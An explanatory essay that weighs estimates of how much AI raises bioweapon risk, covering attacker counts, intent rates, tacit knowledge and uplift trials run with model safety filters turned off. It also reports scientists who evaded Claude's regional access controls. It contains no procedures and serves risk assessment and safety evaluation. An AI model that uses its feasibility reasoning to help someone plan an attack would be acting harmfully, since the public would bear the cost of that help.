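Several organisations have spent far more than $30,000 on biological weapons and achieved little. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of at least $500 million. It failed repeatedly with biological weapons and turned to a chemical one. South Africa spent an estimated $30 million on its biological weapons programme and got little more than poisons for assassinations. Iraq spent an estimated $80 million, and its bombs were ineffective. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University,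 describes both programmes in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

Each of these budgets was at least a thousand times Righetti's estimate of what a lone attacker would need, so these programmes must have lacked something other than money. But their failures don't show that $30,000 is too little. Iraq wanted a military arsenal, a much larger undertaking than the attack Righetti modelled, and all three programmes used the biology of several decades ago. The Soviet Union, which spent about $35 billion, did produce biological weapons in large quantities, so enough money, people and time can overcome the difficulties.

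### Success in the laboratory

Righetti defines the technical work as reconstructing a known virus of moderate difficulty. He estimates that about 20% of the people with doctorates could complete it (5% to 50%), as could 1% of science graduates (0.1% to 4%) and 0.05% of everyone else (0.005% to 0.2%). The intervals, shown in parentheses, are very wide.

When Righetti wrote in 2025, he knew of no published experiment that had tested how well novices do this kind of work, so he relied on opinion and analogy. A 2024 panel of 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance. A larger survey of biosecurity experts and successful forecasters implied a chance of about 1% for science graduates and 11% for people with doctorates. Righetti's 1% agrees with the survey, while his 20% lies between the survey's 11% and the panel's 55–75%.

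As a rough check, he also borrowed error rates from other kinds of skilled work. If a procedure has n actions, each goes wrong with probability e, and any mistake ruins the result, then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

An expert who makes a mistake in 2% of actions would complete 100 actions without a mistake about 13% of the time. A novice who makes four times as many mistakes would do so about 0.02% of the time, which is more than 500 times less often. This exaggerates the gap, because people who notice a mistake can often repeat the step. The calculation is still useful for thinking about AI, since it shows how much a novice could gain from making slightly fewer mistakes or catching them sooner.

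The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about who could succeed. Some thought even a laboratory biologist would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Esvelt suggested to Congress that more than one in twenty people with life-science doctorates might succeed. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that far fewer virologists have these skills than he supposed, and that she had spent half her own doctorate trying to reconstruct one virus.

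### How long attackers keep trying

A novice's chance of success depends a great deal on how long the novice keeps at it. To estimate persistence, Righetti drew on 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 14 plots by lone attackers who mostly used explosives, and the forecasting survey. He even looked at how fast people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. The evidence roughly fits a simple rule, in which half of the remaining people drop out each time the number of months doubles. Among people who put in at least one month,

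share still trying after t months ≈ 1/t

About 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for twelve and 4% for 24. The twelve-month figure could be anywhere from 2% to 30%. Past plots are an unreliable guide because people who give up after a few weeks seldom leave a record, which makes plotters look more persistent than they are. But many of the recorded plots ended in an arrest, and those plotters might otherwise have continued for longer.

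The typical respondent in the survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months' work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these with Righetti's persistence figures gives roughly his overall rate:

| How long the person persists | Share of those who put in a month | Chance of success | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | close to zero | close to zero |
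| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Everyone | 100% | | about 1% |

In Righetti's calculation, the 8% of people who last a year account for 63% of the success, and everyone who lasts at least six months accounts for 85%.

An AI that helped only the most persistent novices could not raise the overall success rate very far. If every science graduate who lasted a year succeeded, the rate would reach 8% or slightly more, compared with 11% in Righetti's AI scenario. To reach 11%, an AI would also have to help people who would otherwise have given up earlier, mostly after three to six months, which Righetti considers a comparatively high threshold.

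He illustrates the effect with ten imaginary attackers. Eight would give up after a month, with a 10% chance of success each, and two would work for three months, with a 50% chance each. On average, 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets people do three months' work in one, the eight also have a 50% chance each, which accounts for the entire rise in the average from 1.8 to five.

Persistence also affects how analysts should use an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people given AI with people given only other resources. In Righetti's scenario, a three-month trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the work, and he adds the full 10 percentage points to the laboratory success rate. But people in a trial have a reason to stay to the end, whereas he estimates that only about a third of attackers would last three months. The increase among attackers should therefore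 be smaller than 10 points, unless AI lets people finish well before three months or helps the more persistent attackers much more. AI might make up some of the difference by keeping attackers motivated. Righetti mentions this possibility but holds persistence constant.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If an attack needs a lot of it, better instructions won't help a novice much, whether they come from a textbook or a chatbot.

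Ouagrham-Gormley has made the fullest historical case that skill and organisation have been bigger obstacles to making biological weapons than materials. She argues that these weapons have been much harder to make than most people suppose, for small groups as well as for states. In an online symposium on her book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) agreed that her research, which included interviews with former weapons scientists, was outstanding.

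Ouagrham-Gormley's more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI. Her main example is a weapon that one Soviet institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The factory's staff were professionals with a state's resources, and they received samples and extensive written procedures, but they could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the procedure to the new site then took three more years.

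She explains such failures by noting that teams and organisations hold knowledge that no single member has. This knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up, and secrecy makes it harder to rebuild. A person working alone therefore can't have all of it. A novice also can't tell whether an AI's advice is right, and even correct advice has to be adapted to local conditions. She also criticises threat assessments for concentrating on the first stage of making a weapon, although failures at later stages have held back even large state programmes.

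The Soviet case is good evidence that written instructions were not enough to start large-scale production at an unfamiliar site, but weaker evidence about whether one person could produce a small amount of a known virus today. Righetti notes that many of the well-known examples of tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory procedures have become simpler since. Lynn Eden, who introduced the 2016 symposium, asked whether Ouagrham-Gormley's claims would still hold for newer methods of gene editing, and how anyone would know. Unlike a written procedure, an AI can answer questions about what went wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the user can't judge the answers, but this matters less the more often the answers are right.

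In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey challenge the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects us. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that much of what such a project requires can be put into words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about reconstructing a virus. The models gave accurate guidance, and Brent and McKelvey conclude that AI could already guide motivated people to biological weapons.

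The dialogues show that even models much weaker than today's had the information, but not whether a novice could have used it, which is the point in dispute. The bomber's success shows that someone without a professional team can complete difficult technical work, but he was making a chemical explosive, and chemicals are more predictable than living things. We also can't infer from one success how many others would have failed, so his case doesn't help much in choosing between a success rate of 0.1% and one of 4%.

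In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio propose treating tacit knowledge as a spectrum. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual skills in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole procedure and spot common faults takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. Very many people have those skills. In 2022 alone, American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields.

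Students have teachers and working laboratories, so counting them shows that people can learn the basic skills, but not that someone working alone could finish a dangerous project. The argument also depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route. Ouagrham-Gormley holds that people always have to adapt a procedure to where they use it, and Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that this skill takes months to years to acquire.

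By Righetti's figures, about a third of the people who put in a first month of learning would last three months, but only 4% would last two years, so the number of capable attackers depends heavily on which estimate of the learning time is right. One synthetic biologist he interviewed thought most people might need 9 to 12 months, by which time about one in ten would still be trying. AI could change the count most by shortening the learning time, even if every attacker still had to learn some things by hand.

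Experiments might settle this, but more argument about the Soviet Union is unlikely to. SecureBio's scientists are working on such experiments, and in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* they call it an open empirical question how much of a scientist's expertise is truly tacit.

### About 89,000 people

The last factor in the count is the operational success rate, which is 65% for people with doctorates and 26% for the other two groups in Righetti's detailed table. In his summary tables the success rates are 67% and 33%, but he mislabels them as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The error is clear from the detailed table and the text, and also because the label would mean that experts get caught twice as often as novices.

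Multiplying his best guesses gives the following count:

| Group | People who could afford to try | Laboratory success rate | Operational success rate | People who could attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 |
| Science degrees | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 |
| Total | | | | 97,500 |

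Righetti reports a total of 89,000, with an interval from 23,000 to 405,000. His figure comes from a simulation that draws values from the whole range of each input, so it doesn't match the simple product exactly. The text of his report also gives an operational rate of 50% for novices, adjusted upward for their success in the laboratory. Using that rate for both novice groups would raise the product to about 170,000.

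So even without AI, tens of thousands of people could probably carry out an attack, most of whom have no doctorate in biology. CSET also stresses that biological misuse is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. Lack of skill alone therefore probably doesn't explain why attacks are rare, unless Righetti's success rates are much too high.

In Righetti's AI scenario, the laboratory success rates rise to 40%, 11% and 1%, and the total grows about elevenfold, to 981,000. People with doctorates contribute almost nothing to the increase, because there are so few of them and AI can at most multiply their 20% success rate by five. Nearly half of the increase comes from people without a science degree, whose success rate rises from 0.05% to 1%. That rise is a large assumption, because the trial that defines the scenario would test only science graduates. But it affects the risk less than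 the count, because he considers this group the least likely to try.

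## Counting who would try

If some 89,000 people could already carry out an attack, we need to explain why nobody has yet caused an epidemic on purpose. Righetti's answer is that hardly anyone wants to. He multiplies the number of capable people by the intent rate, the share of people who would start a serious attempt in a given year. His best guess for this rate is one in 33 million, which reduces the total far more than any other factor. By comparison, about one science graduate in 400 could carry out an attack.

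The intent rate is also the input he knows least about. His 90% credible interval for the rate among science graduates spans a factor of 100, compared with 40 for their laboratory success rate and seven for their operational success rate. He expects further research to narrow the intent interval less than the others, although government agencies with private information might do better.

Righetti counts only people who take steps of their own to cause a pandemic and who put in at least a month of serious effort. More people would press a button to start one, and still more would tell a pollster that a pandemic might be good for the planet.

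### Four methods and four answers

He begins with past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons. The main source is a database that Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes for START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Righetti found 48 cases in it of individuals who pursued biological weapons between 1993 and 2024. He set aside the 35 that involved toxins, which can't spread from person to person, and assumed that half of the remaining 13 people had a degree:

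13 × 0.5 ÷ (21 million graduates × 30 years) ≈ 0.01 per million people a year

This figure would be too high if few of the 13 wanted an epidemic, and too low if other attempts never reached the database. He assumes that the two errors roughly cancel. Rose Hadshar reviewed the histories of organisations that had pursued unconventional weapons and expected that only two or three would have tried to cause an epidemic if the biology had been feasible. Her count gives a rate of about 0.002 per million.

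Righetti also compares such attempts with other rare kinds of violence. He guesses they are about as common as plots by Americans to assassinate their president, of which he counts 32 since the Second World War. In his appendix, he divides these by the adult population and the number of years, and gets one plot per 400 million people a year, or 0.0025 per million. In his main table, he instead divides all 32 plots by 400 million and reports a rate of about 0.1 per million, which is more than 30 times too high.

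For his third method, he used the sizes of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist views that could justify an epidemic. He then used data on jihadists, the far right and environmental protesters to estimate how many would act. The result was one attempt by an American every ten years or so, a rate of 0.0005 per million. This is probably too low, because some attackers have no ideology or make one up afterwards.

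Finally, he uses the forecasting survey that also informed his laboratory success rates, which 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters answered. The typical answer implied a rate of about 10 per million for people with expert training and 0.1 per million for others. If the first figure were right, about three people with doctorates in laboratory biology would make a serious attempt every two years. Two respondents' answers implied a rate of one in 1,000, which Righetti calls absurd. He suspects some people misread the question, and he treats the survey as an upper limit.

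| Method | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts | 0.01 (science graduates) | Errors roughly cancel |
| Other rare violence | 0.1 in the main table, 0.0025 in the appendix | Roughly comparable |
| Extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower limit |
| Survey | 1 to 100 (doctorates), 0.01 to 100 (science graduates) | Upper limit |

The highest figure in the table is five million times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from survey answers that hardly anyone would defend, but even the methods based on past events give figures that differ severalfold.

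### The chosen values

Righetti gives the survey less weight than the other methods but follows it in assigning a higher rate to people with doctorates, who are more aware that the option exists and more likely to succeed. The last column of this table shows his rates multiplied by the size of each group.

| Group | Intent rate per million people a year | 90% credible interval | Serious attempts this implies |
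|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology doctorates | 0.3 | 0.03 to 3 | One every 22 years |
| Science degrees | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 | Three every five years |
| Everyone else | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.3 | Two a year |

Together, the rates imply two to three serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in 30 years, nearly all of which would fail. The database contains 13 attempts by individuals over a similar period, and not all of those people wanted an epidemic. The chosen values can therefore be right only if most attempts leave no public record. That is possible, because Righetti estimates that two-thirds of the people who work on an attempt for a month give up before the third month.

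Still, the rate for science graduates looks high by his own standards. It is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, which he puts at one per 66 million adults a year, yet he believes that attempts to cause an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. This may be partly because he counts all attempts, including abandoned ones, while the shootings are completed attacks. But in his appendix, he also averages the methods for people without expert training and gets 0.001 per million, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. His main estimate is outside that interval and 30 times higher, so using the appendix's figure would reduce the estimated risk from science graduates by the same factor.

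### Why so few people may want to

Americans commit between 50 and 80 homicides per million people a year, so even the wish to kill one person is uncommon. Most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible. They usually want attention for a cause, which they can get with much less trouble from a bombing or an assassination. A contagious disease could also kill the people they claim to fight for. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

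In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI summarises interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They make a similar argument, that biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or decide when it will spread, while guns, bombs and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable. The historical record fits this account. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks with unconventional weapons that Binder counts since 1990, only 28 were biological, and all the biological ones since 2011 have used toxins.

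Sceptics also point to the thousands of biologists who earn doctorates every year. Transformer notes that more people have advanced training now than 25 years ago, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. If a lack of skill were all that held attackers back, people with the skill should have carried out more attacks.

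The absence of epidemic attacks is good evidence that trained people rarely want to attack, but it doesn't establish how rarely. If 89,000 people had been capable for the past 25 years, and any who tried would have carried out a visible attack, there have been about 2.2 million person-years without an epidemic attack. With an intent rate of 1.35 per million people per year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in that time, so we can be fairly confident only that the true rate is lower than that. Righetti's figure of 0.3 for people with doctorates is well below this limit, but a rate three or four times as high would be too.

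The argument is even weaker if fewer biologists are capable of an attack than their degrees suggest. Two experts gave Olvera very different estimates of how many people in American universities had the necessary skills and access. Matt Sharkey of RAND thought it was 6,000 to 10,000, while Michael Montague thought it was 40 to 70. If Montague is right, we can infer very little about intent from the lack of attacks, because hardly anyone could have carried one out. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge or something else is the barrier.

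### What the record leaves out

Past attempts are a poor guide to the intent rate if many of them never become public. American state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideological plots they stop, and police may prefer to keep a case quiet. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents.

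Binder's team relied entirely on public sources and had to go back over earlier years because some cases came to light late. More than a third of the individuals in its database of attackers operated in the United States, which Binder thinks mostly reflects the openness of American courts. China reported 22 events in 1998, all by one group, and only two in the rest of the 35-year period. The team doesn't know the education of 393 of the 541 people in the database, so Righetti's assumption that half of the relevant attackers had degrees has less support than it appears to have. The database of terrorist events also excludes purely criminal cases, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at American presidents since 2012. Murderers with personal grudges may matter as much to an estimate of intent as those with ideological motives.

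A long-run average can also mislead because terrorism comes in waves. Binder traces the main surges in unconventional attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Lone attackers can follow such waves too. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and about half were by attackers with no links to a group. Some studies suggest that news coverage of suicides and mass shootings leads to imitation, and a well-publicised biological attack might too. But COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or the Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, even though it showed what a pandemic can do.

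There are also people who would not mind killing indiscriminately. Righetti cites doomsday cults, people who think that humanity should die out, and radical environmentalists who have written online that they would welcome a new human disease. A lone attacker has fewer comrades to keep from harm than an organisation does. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them.

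These examples show that the motive exists, but not that it is common. Righetti used four methods to estimate the intent rate, and got the lowest rate by estimating how many people hold such beliefs and would act on them. Someone who expects a high rate therefore has to rely mainly on unrecorded attempts or attackers without an ideology, and there is little public evidence about either.

### Whether AI would change intent

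AI probably changes what people want to do as well as what they can do, though it is simpler to assume that it changes only the latter. Someone with little reason to start a project that would take a year and have a 1% chance of success might find it worthwhile if it took three months and had a 20% chance. Righetti uses this contrast to explain why experts may be more willing to try, and the same reasoning applies to a novice whose chances AI improves.

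Some historical evidence supports this. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, studied lone attackers and small independent cells that had pursued unconventional weapons. These attackers' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal organisations, and the attackers seemed largely to match their ambitions to their abilities. If so, past plots may have been small partly because the plotters thought they could manage nothing larger, and better tools could make future plotters more ambitious. However, the study covers people who had already chosen an unconventional weapon, so it is weaker evidence about how many others would make that choice.

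In his AI scenario, Righetti doubles the intent rate to 0.06 per million for science graduates and 0.02 per million for everyone else, but leaves it at 0.3 per million for people with doctorates. This doubles the risk from the first two groups, on top of any increase from AI improving their skills. The doubling is a judgement and may be too cautious. In his baseline, people with doctorates are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and ten times as likely to try. If they are more willing to try mostly because they are more likely to succeed, an elevenfold rise in the graduates' success rate should much more than double the graduates' willingness. But people with doctorates also know more about the option and think about it more often, and AI wouldn't necessarily lead other people to do either.

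People's beliefs about what AI can do also affect whether they try, and news coverage influences those beliefs. Exaggerated reports could lead to more attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. Olvera raises the possibility that, over a longer period, large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest in biological weapons.

The usual reply is that attackers prefer methods they know. AI that helps someone plan a biological attack can also help with a bomb or a cyberattack, so Olvera concludes that AI doesn't yet significantly change which method attackers choose. In Binder's data, at least 12 of 32 abandoned plots with unconventional weapons led to a conventional plot. But the switch isn't always final. One Islamic State cell in Australia gave up on a chemical attack, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals.

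How far this reply reassures us depends on why attackers prefer familiar methods. If they avoid biological weapons mainly because the work is difficult, AI could weaken that preference. If they avoid them because nobody can aim or control a disease, AI will make little difference to most terrorists, however easy it makes the work. The exceptions are the few who want to kill indiscriminately, for whom the lack of control is no drawback, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

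### Five cases among Claude's users

AI companies may be able to supply evidence that terrorism databases lack, because they can see what people ask their systems to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for research that could help develop biological weapons. The company knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private firm.

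All five cases involved working scientists, three studying viruses and two studying toxins. One virus case began when a grant application for work at a military research institute came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. In another, a researcher at a credible institution exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about an early-stage project, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In the third, a user had Claude draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The two scientists studying toxins worked in state-supported programmes and described largely medical aims, though one told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports.

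The users had bypassed controls meant to keep Claude out of certain countries, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, or claim that any of them intended harm. It presented the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are doing research with both peaceful and harmful uses, not as evidence of an imminent threat.

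The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* went somewhat further, referring to "several potential plots". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody was announcing a wish to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was even more cautious, telling Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, funding and institutions, and whether the country had such a programme. Getting around access controls could suggest secrecy, but it could also mean that scientists wanted the best available tools for their careers.

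We can't calculate an intent rate from the five cases. We would need the number of people who set out to cause an epidemic and the size of the population they came from, and we don't know that any of these scientists set out to cause one. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so the sample doesn't show how common such activity is. Its broader search covered 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

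These users also differ from the people Righetti is trying to count, who act alone and without direction from a state. A developer could get closer to his intent rate by counting users who say they want to cause mass deaths and then keep working towards it for at least a month. Even that count would miss people who hide their purpose, use another company's model, or use no AI at all.

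## Measuring what AI adds: trials with and without AI

To test whether AI makes people better at laboratory work, researchers can give it to some people and withhold it from others. These uplift trials are the closest thing to a direct measurement of AI's effect in an estimate like Righetti's, though no experiment can show how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

### How an uplift trial works

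The organisers recruit people with similar backgrounds and divide them at random into two groups. One group gets AI and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates, or their ratio.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or better with computers than people who don't, and so would have done better anyway. Randomization spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, and more reliably when the groups are larger. The control group also needs the resources an ordinary person would have. Otherwise, the measured effect of AI would include what people can learn from search engines and videos.

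Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the organisers need a harmless task that requires similar skills. They also decide in advance what counts as success, and the people who judge the results shouldn't know which group a sample came from. Otherwise a researcher who expects AI to help might unintentionally grade the AI group generously, or afterwards pick the one measure on which that group did well.

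In Righetti's calculation, a laboratory trial informs only the laboratory success rate, not the number of people who could afford an attempt, the operational success rate or the intent rate. Risk can therefore rise by less than the uplift measured in a trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

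### Two studies from early 2024

The first well-known trials tested planning on paper. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced either one. The models also refused some requests, so the study may have missed part of what they could do.

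OpenAI ran a larger study with 50 people who had doctorates and 50 students. Among the participants given AI, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often, and the students used the standard version. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with AI scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. These differences weren't significant either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that controlled studies after the first alarming demonstrations found limited evidence that AI added much to what people could already do with the internet.

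Neither study is of much use for judging today's models, since OpenAI has since moved from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. In a 2026 personal post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Righetti points out that developers could once rule out some risks because their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, he argues, developers need trials with people to find out what a high score means in practice.

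### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far is Active Site's, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and more than four in five studied science or engineering. Righetti was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

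Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four of its members later reported using any. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the organisers assigned the groups.

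Hong and colleagues treated three of the five tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) as the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three, and they counted dropouts as failures. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). People with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI could have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between, including none. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval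 from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

The results for single tasks look more favourable to AI. This table combines the success rates in Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with the ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
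| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. The strongest sign that AI helped is in growing cells, which the AI group also managed about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. That difference is significant but deserves some caution, because leaving out people who missed sessions partly undoes the random assignment, and when researchers test several tasks separately, one may look significant by luck.

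AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks in the table into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. But the steps of a task follow one another, so a few people who get unusually far raise the figures for several steps at once, which makes this result weaker evidence than it sounds. How far each person got is a better measure. Using it, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

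They also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence. Its ratio of 0.79 is for finishing all three core tasks, for which the pooled model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The pooled estimates draw on many more successes than the nine in the main comparison, so they are probably a better guide to whether AI helped at all. But they chose this analysis after seeing the results, when it is easier to settle on a method that finds an effect.

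The trial also provides a check on estimates that multiply the success rates of separate stages. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, which required them to succeed at growing cells first. If these successes were independent, only about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did. In the AI group, the expected figure was 3% and the actual figure was 5.2%. The numbers of people are tiny, but the results illustrate why multiplying average success rates can give too low a figure, because people who pass one stage tend to be better than average at the next.

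### How participants used the AI

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description. By the last week, people in the AI group thought AI was less helpful than they had in week two, while people in the other group had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

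Participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The AI may not have helped much, or struggling participants may have asked it more questions, which would hide any benefit. The organisers assigned access to AI at random but let participants choose how much to use it, so comparing heavier and lighter users can't separate these explanations.

About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Test questions don't reveal this weakness because experts write them in technical language and include the relevant details.

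### Plans that couldn't have worked

The AI group did worst, relative to the internet group, at assembling DNA. People do part of this task on a computer, where they choose a design and a method before starting the practical work. According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. It looked as if nearly four in five of the people with a sound plan had failed in the laboratory, which fitted the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier.

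Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, came to a different view after going through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. The authors work at SecureBio and RAND. They found that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people had the wrong design, and another four had the right design but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plans could have worked:

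share who completed the task = share with a workable plan × share of those who then succeeded

12/77 = 29/77 × 12/29, or 16% ≈ 38% × 41%

So the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper limit because the people with unworkable plans might have failed at that stage anyway. Those people may well have been less able on average, and if so, 41% is too high for the group as a whole.

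The recount weakens the case for treating the trial as evidence of a barrier that only practice can overcome. Jia and colleagues had warned against relying on such a barrier a few days earlier. But the recount covers only the AI group. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people completed the same task, and without a similar recount we can't tell whether they planned better than the AI group or had better manual skills. The AI's mistakes may have cancelled out help it gave elsewhere, which would fit its users being ahead at every step of this task except the last.

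Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind the unworkable plans and that they cope better with badly written prompts. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high for the reason already given, and finishing all three core tasks would still have depended on the other two. The finding about newer models also comes from checking their advice, and nobody has yet observed novices trying to follow it.

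### Computer tasks and laboratory work

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects than trials of laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* contrasts this with Hong and colleagues' result and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

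The ratio doesn't show how low the scores were. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. (Dividing those rounded averages gives about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a different way of combining the tasks.) But the problems were hard, and novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

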